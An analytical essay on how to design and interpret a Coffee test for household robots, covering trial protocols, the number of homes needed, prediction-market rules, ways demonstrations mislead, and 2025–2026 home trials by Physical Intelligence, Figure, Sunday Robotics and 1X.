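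**Can a person help from a distance?** The published rules forbid physical help but do not mention a remote operator. A company that sells home robots might reasonably allow some remote advice, because one employee who occasionally helps a hundred robots costs little. A test that is meant to inform the question of AI takeover should allow no human help beyond the householder's answers, because its aim is to find out whether machines can do without people. Remote computing should be allowed, since a robot that takes its plans from an AI system in a data centre is still autonomous. A ban on internet access would be easy to enforce, but it would exclude these robots too. It is better to leave the connection on, record the traffic and put an observer in the room with the company's staff.

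The householder can also give too much help. A robot could ask where the filters are, then which way up they go, then how to open the lid, until the householder had done most of the thinking. The householder should answer as they would for a guest, and the testers should publish how many questions the robot asked.

**Can the robot practise?** Hall's ten-year-old gets a week of practice with coffee in a variety of homes, so a ban on training with coffee would hold the robot to a stricter standard than the child. A ban would make a pass more impressive, but it would be almost impossible to enforce, since the web pictures and text used to train these models include plenty of coffee. A rule about the homes is easier to enforce. The company should receive no address, floor plan or photograph beforehand, and should have no recordings from those homes. The trial is then zero-shot with respect to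 the home, meaning the developers have not trained or adjusted the system for that place. It is not zero-shot with respect to making coffee, so the company should disclose how much the robot has practised.

### A protocol that others could repeat

These choices can be combined into a test that an independent laboratory could run.

1. Before the first trial, the testers publish the area, the kinds of home they will exclude, the number of homes and examples of mistakes that count as failure.
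2. They draw addresses at random, ask the households to take part and record the refusals.
3. The company hands over the robot and does not change its software until the last trial is over.
4. An observer with no ties to the company puts the robot outside the front door and starts a clock. The householder waits inside.
5. The robot has 20 minutes to get itself invited in, find out what the householder wants, make it from what the home contains and serve it in another room.
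6. The householder may answer questions but may not touch the robot or the equipment. No other person may advise or control the robot.
7. The attempt fails if the robot runs out of time, needs forbidden help, collides with someone or something, breaks anything, leaves behind a mess or a danger, or serves coffee that the householder would send back.
8. The testers publish the result and an uncut video from every home, including homes where they had to stop early.

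Item 7 is somewhat stricter than everyday life, where people would probably tolerate a robot brushing against a door frame. But Adams and colleagues include walls and furniture in their rule, and a rule that covers them is easier to apply than one about how hard the robot may bump into them. The testers can also report a second figure that ignores harmless contact.

The main result is the whole-task success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes every step. Partial scores can help engineers find the weak step, but an attempt in which the robot does everything except pour the coffee is still a failure.

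### How many homes

A robot that makes coffee in one unfamiliar home has shown that it can be done. It has shown very little about how often the robot would succeed elsewhere. The calculation is short. If the robot's true success rate is p, and the homes are a random sample, the chance of success in all n homes is pⁿ. The 95% lower bound is the value of p at which an unbroken run would have a chance of only 5%:

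pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

If the true success rate were below this bound, n successes in a row would be less than 5% likely. The table gives the bound for several numbers of homes. The last two columns give the chance that a robot with a known success rate would succeed in every home.

| Homes, with no failures | 95% lower bound on success rate | Chance that a 95% reliable robot passes | Chance that a 99% reliable robot passes |
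|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 37% | 86% | 97% |
| 10 | 74% | 60% | 90% |
| 30 | 90% | 21% | 74% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% | 55% |
| 299 | 99% | almost 0% | 5% |

One success is compatible with a robot that fails in 19 homes out of 20. The variant Gunz quotes uses three homes, which raises the lower bound on the success rate only to 37%. Ten homes are enough to detect a robot that works about half the time, since it would have roughly one chance in a thousand of succeeding in all of them. A claim of 95% reliability requires 59 successes in a row.

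The table also shows the drawback of demanding a perfect record. A robot that really is 95% reliable would almost always fail a 59-home test, and one that is 99% reliable would fail it nearly half the time. Testers can instead allow a failure or two and run more trials. They need 93 homes to reach the same 95% bound with one failure, and 124 with two. They must choose the number of homes in advance, because the bound is no longer valid if they keep adding homes until the figures look good.

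Repeated trials in one kitchen cannot replace trials in more homes. Sixty successes in the same kitchen may show that the robot is reliable there, but they cover only one unfamiliar home. Sixty flats in one new building are not much better if they all have the same layout and appliances. The formula also assumes that the robot stays the same throughout. If it learns from each home, its success rate may rise during the test, and a single average would hide the improvement.

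A sensible first test would cover 30 homes. That is enough to distinguish a good robot from a lucky one, and two observers covering three homes a day between them could finish in ten working days. Showing that robots could work without supervision would require far more evidence, because a robot that did 20 household tasks a day at 95% reliability would fail once a day on average.

### What a prediction market would count

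Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, has a market on whether a robot will pass the Coffee test before 2029. The market's price is a forecast of whether a robot will meet the market's rules, which differ from Hall's test in several ways. The robot must enter an unfamiliar home, find the kitchen, avoid obstacles, and cope with different lighting and floor surfaces. It must identify and use kitchen equipment, put the steps in a logical order, adjust to the equipment available, and produce a properly prepared cup within 20 minutes. Somebody must publish a report on the robot's design and performance, and a scientific journal or a relevant media outlet must cover the result.

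The robot does not have to knock, explain itself, ask how the householder likes their coffee or serve it in another room. Manifold's rules require it to move around the home autonomously, but they don't explicitly ban remote control of its hands. They also mention "various" tools and variations in equipment, but don't specify how many homes. A strict judge could read that as requiring several trials, while a lenient one could accept a single good video with a technical report and a news story.

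| Version | Where | Door, taste and serving | Time limit | Help from people | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | A typical house or apartment, number not stated | Yes | None | Answers from the householder, no physical help | Not stated |
| Shorter version in MIRI | An average American house | No | None | Not stated | Not stated |
| Manifold | An unfamiliar home, number not stated | No | 20 minutes | Autonomous navigation required, remote control of the hands not mentioned | Public report, plus journal or media coverage |
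| Variant in Gunz | Three unfamiliar places as complex as an ordinary home | Not stated | None | Not stated | No mistakes |

A yes on Manifold would therefore be good evidence that some robot had made coffee once in an unfamiliar home, but little evidence of the capability date. The same is true of another Manifold market, on the year of the first pass, because it opens with the same rule. Metaculus, another forecasting site, has a much broader question on whether AI will be a competent cook in any given kitchen by the end of 2029. A robot could make coffee well for years before it could cook dinner, so the Metaculus forecast isn't directly comparable with Manifold's.

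Requiring documentation can also make a market resolve late or wrongly. In a parody market on Manifold with similar wording, traders bet on whether a human will pass before 2040. According to its description, no human has demonstrated a pass. Traders put the chance at 76%. Almost every adult can do the task, but hardly anyone would publish a report about it. A company with useful robots in thousands of homes might not bother to stage the test either.

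### How a claimed pass can mislead

The most common problem is that the company chooses the homes and measures its own results. Sunday Robotics, which makes a wheeled home robot, has published a 99% success rate on one household chore. The trade newsletter Humanoid Guide calls this self-graded homework, because Sunday selected the homes and the task and took the measurements itself. The figure could still be correct, but a reader cannot tell how many homes Sunday considered and rejected, and outsiders have to repeat the trial before anyone can treat the result as a standard.

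Preparation can make a home much easier for a robot without making it look artificial. The Florida broadcaster WFTV contrasts a demonstration in a carefully prepared room with the harder job of entering an unfamiliar home and finishing a task after things have changed. Suppose a video shows a robot walking up to a pod machine with a full water tank, a capsule already inside and a cup under the spout. The robot only has to find a button and press it, because someone has done the searching, carrying, measuring and positioning off camera. A useful check is to list every object that has to move between the robot's arrival and the first sip, and see which ones the robot moved.

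Sometimes the human help is visible. A photograph with the University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* shows a robot pouring water from a kettle into a cup that a person is holding. Pouring towards a moving hand is in some ways harder than pouring into a cup on a table, but under Hall's rules the person would be giving physical help, and the attempt would fail. The Edinburgh team was studying how robots handle a busy kitchen, so the demonstration is misleading only if someone else reports it as a Coffee test.

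A hidden operator is harder to spot. The robot may move the same way whether a neural network or a person with a headset is controlling it, and a good operator will recover from mistakes in a way that looks intelligent. "Autonomous" can also refer to only part of the task, such as walking to the kitchen. The company should state whether anyone could send commands during the attempt, whether anyone did, and how many times. If it doesn't say, it is safest to assume that the video shows only what the hardware can do.

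The robot may also have seen the home before. On the Manifold market, one trader took a company's launch video as a sign that a robot would pass in 2026. Someone replied with a link to another video and complained that the company was still gathering training data in its first customers' homes. That is a legitimate way to improve a robot, but a later success in one of those homes would not count as a success in an unfamiliar one.

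Editing can hide pauses, a change of batteries or a person stepping in to pick up a dropped filter. Speeding up the footage can hide a failure to meet the time limit. An uncut video at normal speed solves these problems, but the company can still choose which attempt to publish. If a robot succeeds only 20% of the time, a company that films one attempt in each of ten homes has an 89% chance of recording at least one success. The video of that success could be genuine, with no operator, preparation or cuts, even though the robot usually fails.

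## What a pass would show about generality

A robot that made coffee in 30 randomly chosen homes without a failure would almost certainly be good at making coffee. Whether it could also change a bin bag or mend a pump would depend on how it had acquired that skill.

In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams and colleagues argue that the Coffee test is extremely hard to cheat. They think the only reasonably economical way to pass is to build a robot with general learning skills, which could then learn any similar household chore. Their main reason is that the obvious shortcut would cost too much. A team could store a description of every coffee maker ever sold, but kitchens also differ in their worktops and containers, and programmers would have to write out the arm movements for each combination. With 200 coffee makers, 50 kinds of container and 100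 worktop layouts (invented figures), they would have to write a million sequences.

This is a convincing argument against programming by hand. It is weaker now that developers can train a neural network on demonstrations of one chore, because the network can then do the chore on a worktop it has never seen, at least if the worktop is similar enough. Adams and colleagues did worry about a related shortcut for tests with a long list of tasks, the "big switch statement", in which a simple selector chooses between narrow programs, one for each task. But if one narrow program can cope with the differences between kitchens, a test with a single task is even easier to pass, because it needs only that program.

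### Paying for coffee practice

Fernando Flores can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee, according to the Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*. He works for Encord, a start-up that sells recordings of robot movements for up to $1,000 an hour. He uses remote control to make robot arms lift a coffee pot, fill a mug and put the pot back. Then he empties the mug by hand and starts again, hundreds of times. He varies the mug's position and the other objects on the counter. When he spills, he deletes the recording, so a robot trained on his work would learn little about what to do after a spill.

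A robot can learn a simple task from surprisingly few demonstrations. OPB's *ChatGPT can help write an essay* (2025) describes a robot that learns from 50 to 100 repetitions. An early Figure humanoid learned to operate a pod coffee machine from ten hours of video, though Sprudge notes that someone had to fill the tank and position the cup.

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, published in September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 everyday tasks to push robots beyond what training on demonstrations could do. A general-purpose robot had to complete each task autonomously, in an uncut video at normal speed, taking at most ten times as long as Holson did. He thought robots trained this way were held back by having no sense of touch or force, fingers that did little more than open and close, and a precision of only one to three centimetres. He expected using a key or spreading peanut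 butter to expose these weaknesses, which folding a towel doesn't.

Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 tasks within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Its robots had no force sensors, so they judged how hard a knife was pressing by watching the bread squash. Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more, and he admits he wildly underestimated what cameras and simple grippers could do. The claim that making coffee requires general learning skills is a similar prediction, and it could be wrong in the same way.

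Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company's engineers took a model already trained on many kinds of robot work and trained it further on each task, mostly with under nine hours of new data. The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, which is enough for a medal because Holson's rules require only one good video. When the engineers started from an ordinary vision-language model with no earlier robot training, it failed at every task.

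Adams and colleagues are partly right, since a little practice seems to be enough only for a robot that has already had broad training. But learning a chore from nine hours of demonstrations is very different from doing it unprepared in a stranger's house. Holson told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence's robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data.

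This gives a rough idea of the cost of training a robot specifically for the Coffee test. At Encord's top price, nine hours of data costs $9,000. If it takes three tenfold steps to get from one table to most kitchens, a company would need 9,000 hours, or $9 million. The number of steps is a guess, but a well-funded company could afford $9 million for a famous test. At $9 million each, a thousand chores would cost $9 billion, close to the $10 billion that the Miami Herald gives for all investment in robotics in 2026. The true cost would probably be lower, because practice at one chore can help with another. Even so, it would be much easier to pay for a robot that passes the Coffee test than to pay for general ability one chore at a time.

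### Telling a specialist from a generalist

We would normally expect a person who can make coffee in any kitchen to manage the washing-up too. Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT, warned in Scientific American against making the same inference about robots. If a robot that knows only coffee and a robot with general skills would both pass, a pass cannot tell us which one we are looking at. A useful extra trial is one that the two would do very differently on:

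odds that the robot is a generalist, after the trial = odds before × (chance that a generalist gets this result / chance that a specialist does)

Suppose the householder asks for a surprise chore after the coffee, and assume that a generalist robot would manage it 60% of the time and a specialist 5%. A success would multiply the odds that the robot is a generalist by 12. A failure would shift the odds less, multiplying them by about 0.4, because generalists would often fail too. One surprise chore in each of 30 homes would be enough to tell the two apart, since a generalist would complete about 18 and a specialist one or two.

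The testers should keep the list of chores secret. After robots had done most of his first list, Holson published a harder one in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* that includes frying an egg, hammering in a nail and putting on a duvet cover. Because this list is public, companies can practise everything on it. The chores should also require no more strength or dexterity than making coffee, so that a failure can't be blamed on the robot's hands.

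An unusual coffee maker would test how well a robot copes with new equipment. The testers could build one that has never been on sale, so that no company could have recordings of it. They could also break or remove a part. Adams and colleagues point out that a robot could cope with a missing lid just by having seen many pots without one. It would therefore be better to break or remove a different part in each home.

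The most direct check would be for a cooperative company to train a second copy of its model without any recordings of robots making coffee. If the copy did nearly as well as the original, the skill would have to come mostly from general training. This would be expensive, and an auditor would need access to the training data.

### Jobs and laundry

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed a much broader test in 2005. To pass his employment test, machines would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs they could do acceptably would measure progress. Hall, who quotes the proposal in his post for the Foresight Institute, treats the Coffee test as a special case of it. Nilsson's sample list has 22 jobs, including paralegal, roofer's helper, dishwasher and small engine repairer. Hall notes that one of them, "maid and housekeeping cleaner",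 includes everything in the Coffee test.

A robot that passed the Coffee test would therefore have done only a small part of one job. Nilsson's fraction has a weakness as a measure of robots, because software could raise it a long way by doing office work. Only about eight of the 22 jobs are mainly manual, and scoring those separately would be more informative. The employment test would also take far longer to run than the Coffee test, since judging whether a machine is an acceptable roofer's helper might take weeks.

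Laundry is a broader test than making coffee but a narrower one than doing a whole job. Wai-keung Fung, a roboticist at Cardiff Metropolitan University, proposes it as the real test of household robots in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026). Cloth changes shape whenever someone picks it up, one garment can hide another, and a sleeve can slip out of the robot's grip. Fung says no robot can yet reliably handle the whole process, from carrying the basket and sorting the clothes to drying, folding and ironing them.

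Folding alone is a much weaker test. Holson thinks it suits present methods unusually well, because it takes little force, a simple pinch is enough, and an error of a centimetre or two does no harm. Commercial results on laundry are therefore weaker evidence of generality than they seem. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot at a dry cleaner's worked autonomously 92% of the time. It still needed almost five minutes of human help in every hour, in one shop with one kind of work. In some ways, laundry from basket to drawer would be a better measure of general ability than coffee, since it takes longer and involves more varied objects. But a single trial could last hours, and companies could pay people to demonstrate the task, just as they do with coffee.

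### Reading a failure

A failed Coffee test is also ambiguous. Jonathan Roberts, in *Beyond Spectacle*, says that a humanoid doing a complex task has to see the object, judge how hard to grip it, decide where to move it, and notice when something has gone wrong. He thinks recovering from errors is the hardest part. A robot that stands in front of a cupboard until its time runs out looks the same to an observer whether it hasn't seen the handle, doesn't know that the coffee is inside, or is too weak to open the door.

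Sometimes the hardware is clearly at fault. Physical Intelligence could not attempt Holson's hardest laundry task, hanging a shirt with one sleeve inside out, because the robot's gripper was too wide for the sleeve. Testers can check for this by having a person steer the same robot through the task it failed. If the person succeeds, the hardware was good enough. Testers can also tell the robot where the coffee is and repeat the attempt. If it then succeeds, it probably failed the first time because it couldn't find the coffee.

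*RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao et al., 2026) separates the causes more systematically. It tests robots on 26 household tasks, such as heating food in a microwave, in 50 simulated layouts based on a real home, and scores five abilities separately. To test task discovery, the researchers don't tell the robot what to do, and it only has to touch the objects that need attention, so weak hands matter less. To test context reasoning, they give the robot information it must use to touch the right object, such as the drink that suits a person's preferences. Failure recovery trials begin just after something has gone wrong, such as a missed grasp. In robustness trials, someone may move the coffee machine while the robot is pouring in beans. Manipulation trials test whether the robot can carry out a task with explicit instructions.

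There are also four open-ended scenarios in which the robot has to work out for itself what needs doing: preparing dinner, hosting guests, getting ready to leave and tidying a room. The table gives scores out of 100 for three systems. InternVLA-A1.5 is a vision-language-action model. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which here uses the GPT-6 Astra model to write programs that move the robot.

| System | Manipulation | Discovery | Reasoning | Recovery | Robustness | Open-ended |
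|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVLA-A1.5 alone | 11.3 | 0.7 | 10.8 | 23.2 | 44.2 | 1.0 |
| Codex alone | 32.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 8.4 |
| Codex and InternVLA-A1.5 together | 42.5 | 37.2 | 73.3 | 38.6 | 50.8 | 15.4 |

The combined system had the best open-ended score of any that Mao and colleagues tested. Open-ended scores measure progress through a scenario, so 15.4 does not mean that the robot finished 15% of the scenarios. InternVLA-A1.5 and Codex each do badly on their own in these scenarios, for different reasons. InternVLA-A1.5 spent 88% of its time idle or making unproductive movements, and often never started a task. Codex usually chose the right step but could get stuck retrying it until the trial ended. Both problems leave tasks unfinished, but the first calls for a better planner and the second for better control of the arms.

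A simulator might be too easy or too hard, so the researchers also ran some of the tasks on a real robot. Codex's average over the five abilities fell only slightly, from 34.2 to 31.9, and its open-ended score fell from 8.7 to 6.0. The benchmark still provides little evidence about performance in unfamiliar homes, where scores would probably be lower. All 50 layouts derive from one home, and the learned models trained on demonstrations of the same tasks.

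### From kitchens to industrial work

A pass would be good evidence that a robot has the dexterity and adaptability for light work in homes, especially if it also did well on surprise chores. It would be weak evidence about most of the work that keeps AI systems running. A full kettle weighs perhaps 2 kg. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid won the weightlifting title by lifting 16 kg, and a rival fell trying to lift 15 kg, according to EssentiallySports' *Wild Scenes as Robot Taken Out of Competition by Stretcher* (2026). A worker who repairs pumps or power lines often has to handle heavier loads than these while standing somewhere awkward.

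The test reveals almost nothing about endurance either. Thirty homes at 20 minutes each make ten hours of work, whereas the illustrative robot workforce needed 5,000 hours a year from each machine. Making coffee also involves little of what a skilled trade requires, such as finding a fault that nobody has described or knowing which cable is safe to touch. Even using ordinary tools is a separate problem. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress* (2026) reports that the robots in Beijing ran faster than the best human sprinters but struggled to hammer in nails.

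A robot could also fail the Coffee test and still be useful in industry, where engineers can make the surroundings more predictable. At Encord, an operator spends all day steering robot arms as they plug cables into a replica of a data centre's server rack. A robot trained this way might be useless in a kitchen. Targeted training therefore matters to the question of takeover as well as to cheating on the test. Companies could automate much of the physical work behind AI by paying for demonstrations of one valuable task after another, without ever producing a robot that could handle an unexpected chore. Those robots would be least useful for rare breakdowns, because companies can't record demonstrations of repairs they haven't foreseen.

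## How close household robots are to passing

Household robots can do many of the separate steps in the Coffee test, but by early December 2026 no developer appears to have claimed a full pass. The closest thing to a fair trial was in September 2026, when a company sent its robots into 30 homes they had never entered. The robots succeeded in just over half of their attempts at three chores, none of which was making coffee.

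### Six chores, graded

Yann Rivière and Jean-Stanislas Denain graded robots on particular tasks for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. In their report, Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, took the best robot for each task, whatever its shape, and ignored robots that followed a script or had a human operator. They looked at reliability, speed, cost and transfer, meaning whether a robot still succeeds with new objects in a new place. Then they gave each task one of five grades:

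- early research stage, if robots had done only fragments of the task;
- significant limits in lab, if robots had the individual skills but with severe constraints;
- validated in lab, if robots could do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled conditions;
- pilot deployment, if robots were doing it for real in a few places;
- production deployment, if it had proven commercial value.

| Household task | Grade in February 2026 | What was missing |
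|---|---|---|
| Cook a sandwich, pasta and a salad | Early research stage | Whole recipes, and learning new ones from a few examples |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Accurate pouring, and any test with new plants or places |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | One robot that could do the dishes, the storage and the surfaces |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | Removing the bag from an indoor bin and closing it |
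| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Reliable folding of harder or unfamiliar types of clothing |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Success at the first try |

No household task reached the pilot stage. Making coffee probably belongs somewhere in the middle of this table. It is easier than cooking because it needs no chopping and the timing matters less, but harder than folding towels because the robot has to work out which button starts the water. Rivière and Denain found that robots had used few kitchen appliances apart from dishwashers. They also list unfamiliar appliance controls among the unsolved problems.

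They worry less about speed. Household robots were two to ten times slower than people, but a robot that takes half an hour to do the laundry still saves its owner time. Speed matters more in the Coffee test because someone is waiting for a drink, and a 20-minute limit would rule out the slower of these robots.

These grades are based on a careful reading of what companies had published, so they share the weaknesses of company demonstrations. They are still useful because they distinguish what a robot does in its best video from what it can do somewhere new. Rivière and Denain concluded that transfer was the main bottleneck and that readers shouldn't assume it unless a developer had tested it.

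### New homes in 2025

Physical Intelligence tested whether its vision-language-action model, π0.5, could transfer its skills to homes that were absent from the training data (*π0.5*, 2025). The company used the model to control wheeled robots with arms and had them put away dishes, make a bed or clear a bedroom floor. Given an instruction such as "clean the bedroom", the model writes the next step in words, for example to pick up the pillow. It then produces one second of arm movement, divided into 50 parts, and repeats the process.

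Only about 400 hours of the training data came from the kind of robot used in the tests. The rest came from other robots, including fixed arms in other homes, from web pictures and text, and from people talking a robot through chores. The researchers also trained versions of the model without some of these sources. The full model succeeded in 94% of its attempts to put unfamiliar kinds of object into a drawer. Without the web data the rate fell to 74%, and without recordings from other robots it fell below 50%.

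Performance also rose steadily with the number of homes in the training data. After about 100 homes, the model did nearly as well as a version that had trained in the test homes. This is encouraging for efforts to pass the Coffee test, because it suggests that being in an unfamiliar home need not be a large handicap for simple chores. The robot would probably have made its remaining mistakes in a familiar home too.

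These percentages are averages over subtasks, such as the share of objects that ended up in the right place, so they don't measure how often the robot finishes a whole task. In the tests closest to its training, π0.5 completed 83% of subtasks. A robot with an 83% chance of putting away each dish would clear a sink of four dishes only 47% of the time. The company acknowledges that the robot often makes mistakes and doesn't always succeed at first.

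Later models can do a wider range of chores. Rivière and Denain report that π0.6 can fold 50 unfamiliar items of clothing in a new home. The company says a still later model can follow instructions for tasks of several stages with various kitchen appliances in places it has not seen, and can carry skills over from one type of robot to another. That is much closer to making coffee than putting dishes in a sink is. But we can't tell from the company's description of its own model how often the robot would succeed in randomly chosen kitchens.

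### Thirty homes in 2026

Figure's trial of Helix 2.5 comes closest to the protocol for a Coffee test. Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area for the trial, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, and collected no training data in any of them. An earlier model, shown tidying a room in Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, had learned from data collected in the places where it would work.

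The robots had to put scattered toys into a basket, fold towels and make beds. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules, which Figure set beforehand. Figure gave no partial credit, and an attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety. Figure also used the same software version for each chore in every home. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary, reproduces the results from Figure's chart.

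| Chore | Success meant | Time limit | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in the basket | 3 minutes a towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 1 minute a toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners in place, duvet smooth | 1 minute for each pillow and each side | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
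| All three | | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

The robots completed 56% of their trials in the 30 unfamiliar homes. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that percentage for those homes, and the caption to the chart in 腾讯科技 also places the comparison there. Figure's text gives 9% for the robots without pretraining, but the counts in its chart work out to 8.3%.

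"Pretraining" here means that the network first learned from Index, Figure's collection of recordings of human behaviour. Леви explains in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that people film their everyday actions with a phone app or a wearable camera. Figure then trained the network further on each chore, using recordings made elsewhere. The comparison network had the same design and was trained on the same chore recordings, but started from random settings. Figure changed nothing else, and Infobae reports that the evaluations were blind. This is strong evidence that the broad human data caused the improvement, at least on these three chores.

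No single evaluation task made up more than 1.9% of Index, so the network was not trained mainly on any one of the chores it was tested on. On one task, Helix 2.5 also matched the success rate of the earlier Helix 02 with half as much chore-specific data, even though Helix 02 had trained in the place where Figure tested it. In a separate experiment, Figure trained four models on different amounts of Index, the largest eight times the smallest, and errors in predicting movements fell predictably as the data increased. The experiment didn't measure completed chores, so we can't use it to work out how much more data would raise the success rate from 56% to 95%.

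The robots had not been trained in the trial homes or on the objects they handled there. They used each home's own beds, sofas and surfaces, but Figure supplied the toys, towels and bedding. In a Coffee test, the robot has to use whatever the household owns. Figure also trained a separate version of the network for each of the three chores, all from the same base model. Because no single version did all three, the trial is weaker evidence of generality than the variety of tasks might suggest.

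Figure chose the homes and graded its own robots, and Gulf News notes that nobody has independently peer-reviewed the results. If all 420 attempts were independent, the true rate would probably be within five percentage points of 56%. But the robots averaged 14 attempts per home, and a cramped bedroom or a slippery sofa could cause several of them to fail. At the extreme, if each home counted as one observation, the margin would be about 18 points.

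Figure released roughly four hours of video, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). In one demonstration, the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels. At that pace, the 87 successful towel attempts would fill over seven hours, so the video can't show every attempt. In the tidying demonstration, a person handed the robot the basket. The Coffee test forbids physical help, even help this minor.

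Rivière and Denain suggest that a $20,000 robot could find a large market if it did the laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability. Judging by Figure's results, its robots are well short of that. Figure itself cautions that nobody has solved general humanoid robotics, according to Market Business News. In December 2026, DeGeurin's *Robots are finally folding towels* still presented folding a single towel as one of the trickiest things robots were learning to do.

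### Why small errors ruin long chores

The robot's 40% success rate at tidying toys implies a much higher success rate with each toy. If every attempt involved 14 toys and the robot was equally likely to succeed with each, it would have to succeed with each toy about 94% of the time to collect all 14 in 40% of attempts. Without pretraining, the equivalent figure is about 81%. On these assumptions, pretraining raised the success rate per toy by 13 percentage points, which made the robot eight times as likely to finish the chore.

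The same arithmetic applies to coffee. A robot might have to knock, explain itself, reach the kitchen, find the machine, find the coffee, find a cup, add water, load the coffee, start the machine, pour, add milk or sugar, and serve. If it succeeds at each of these 12 steps with probability p, and the steps are independent, then:

whole-task success rate = p¹²

With a 95% success rate at each step, the robot would succeed in only 54% of homes. To succeed in 95% of homes, it would need a rate of about 99.6%, or one failure in roughly 230 tries at a step. Raising the rate from 95% to 98% would more than halve the robot's mistakes at each step, but it would still fail in more than a fifth of homes.

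A dark, cluttered kitchen makes several steps harder at once, so the steps are not independent. If the robot failed at every step in the same 5% of homes, it would complete the whole task in the other 95%, with the same average success rate per step. The true figure for such a robot probably lies between 54% and 95%, and testers can find it only by running whole tasks.

Recovery from errors makes a larger difference. Suppose the robot fails a step, notices, and gets one more try. If r is the share of failures that it notices and can still put right, its success rate for the step becomes:

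p + (1 − p) × r × p

The second p is there because the retry can fail too. The table uses p = 95%.

| Share of failures the robot can retry | Success rate per step | Success rate over 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 54% |
| Half | 97.4% | 73% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 87% |
| All | 99.75% | 97% |

A robot that can correct about 96% of its failures with one retry would reach 95% overall success without getting any better at the first attempt. Improving recovery may be an easier way to make robots reliable than perfecting every grasp.

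Helix 2.5 can already recover from some of its mistakes. When it missed the last toy in the tidying demonstration, it tried again from a different angle, and Infobae reports that it would step back, change its posture or walk round a bed to correct a bad fold. The 56% already includes such recoveries, so the robot presumably succeeded less than 94% of the time on its first try at each toy.

A robot has fewer chances to retry when making coffee than when handling toys. If wet grounds get into the water tank, for example, the robot may have to do a cleaning job it has never learned. Retries also take time, and some will fail for the same reason as the first attempt. A robot that has mistaken gravy granules for instant coffee is likely to make the same mistake again.

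### Robots that have made coffee

Sunday Robotics' Memo is probably the clearest recent case of a robot making coffee without a pod. In *The age of household robots might finally be here*, Jacobs describes the wheeled robot working in a kitchen in Mountain View, California. Memo filled the metal filter holder with ground coffee, pressed the grounds down, locked the holder into an espresso machine, placed a cup, started the machine and delivered the drink. This was much harder than the early Figure robot's work with a pod machine.

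Sunday trains its Memo robot on recordings from people doing chores in $400 gloves. The gloves match the robot's hands and record finger positions and grip strength. This might help with two of the weaknesses of earlier training data, since pressing coffee grounds and locking the filter holder both depend on force.

Memo made its espresso in a demonstration in one kitchen, and the account begins with the robot at the worktop. Memo didn't have to introduce itself, search a stranger's cupboards or work out an unfamiliar machine, so the demonstration covers perhaps half of the Coffee test. One success also gives little idea of how often Memo would succeed even at that half.

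No developer seems to have published a full attempt at the Coffee test in an unfamiliar home in 2026. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports that a small humanoid directed by a general AI model gathered up bags of coffee in an unfamiliar laboratory kitchen, but its task was to tidy up, not to make coffee. Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026) reports that Apple's HALO system, after training in 1,000 virtual homes, had a 91% success rate in real interiors it had not seen. That result is promising, but it would count towards the Coffee test only if the robot had to find and use kitchen equipment.

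### Who is doing the housework?

When a household robot can't do a chore by itself, the company selling it can now have a person operate it remotely. 1X sells a humanoid called NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month, and planned its first American deliveries for 2026. Market Business News reports that NEO comes with only basic autonomy. For a harder chore, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee guides the robot.

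According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the expert wears a virtual-reality headset, sees the home through the robot's cameras and controls its movements. The owner has to schedule the session and give the expert access, and lights on the robot's head change colour while someone is connected. The sessions provide training data, so NEO should need less help with similar chores in future. 1X blocks cooking at first, presumably because it is dangerous.

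In one of the first tests by journalists, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. A person was steering it the whole time, so the test gave no evidence of autonomy, and it gave little reason for confidence in the hardware. 1X has since improved the hands. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes a version that can sense touch and control how hard it grips, but thinks NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can do everyday chores.

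1X is at least open about its use of experts. According to SMARTmania, people remotely controlled some of what Tesla's Optimus robots did when they poured drinks for guests at an event in October 2024, and Elon Musk didn't mention this on stage. Anyone who judged from that event how well the robots could serve drinks on their own would have badly overestimated them.

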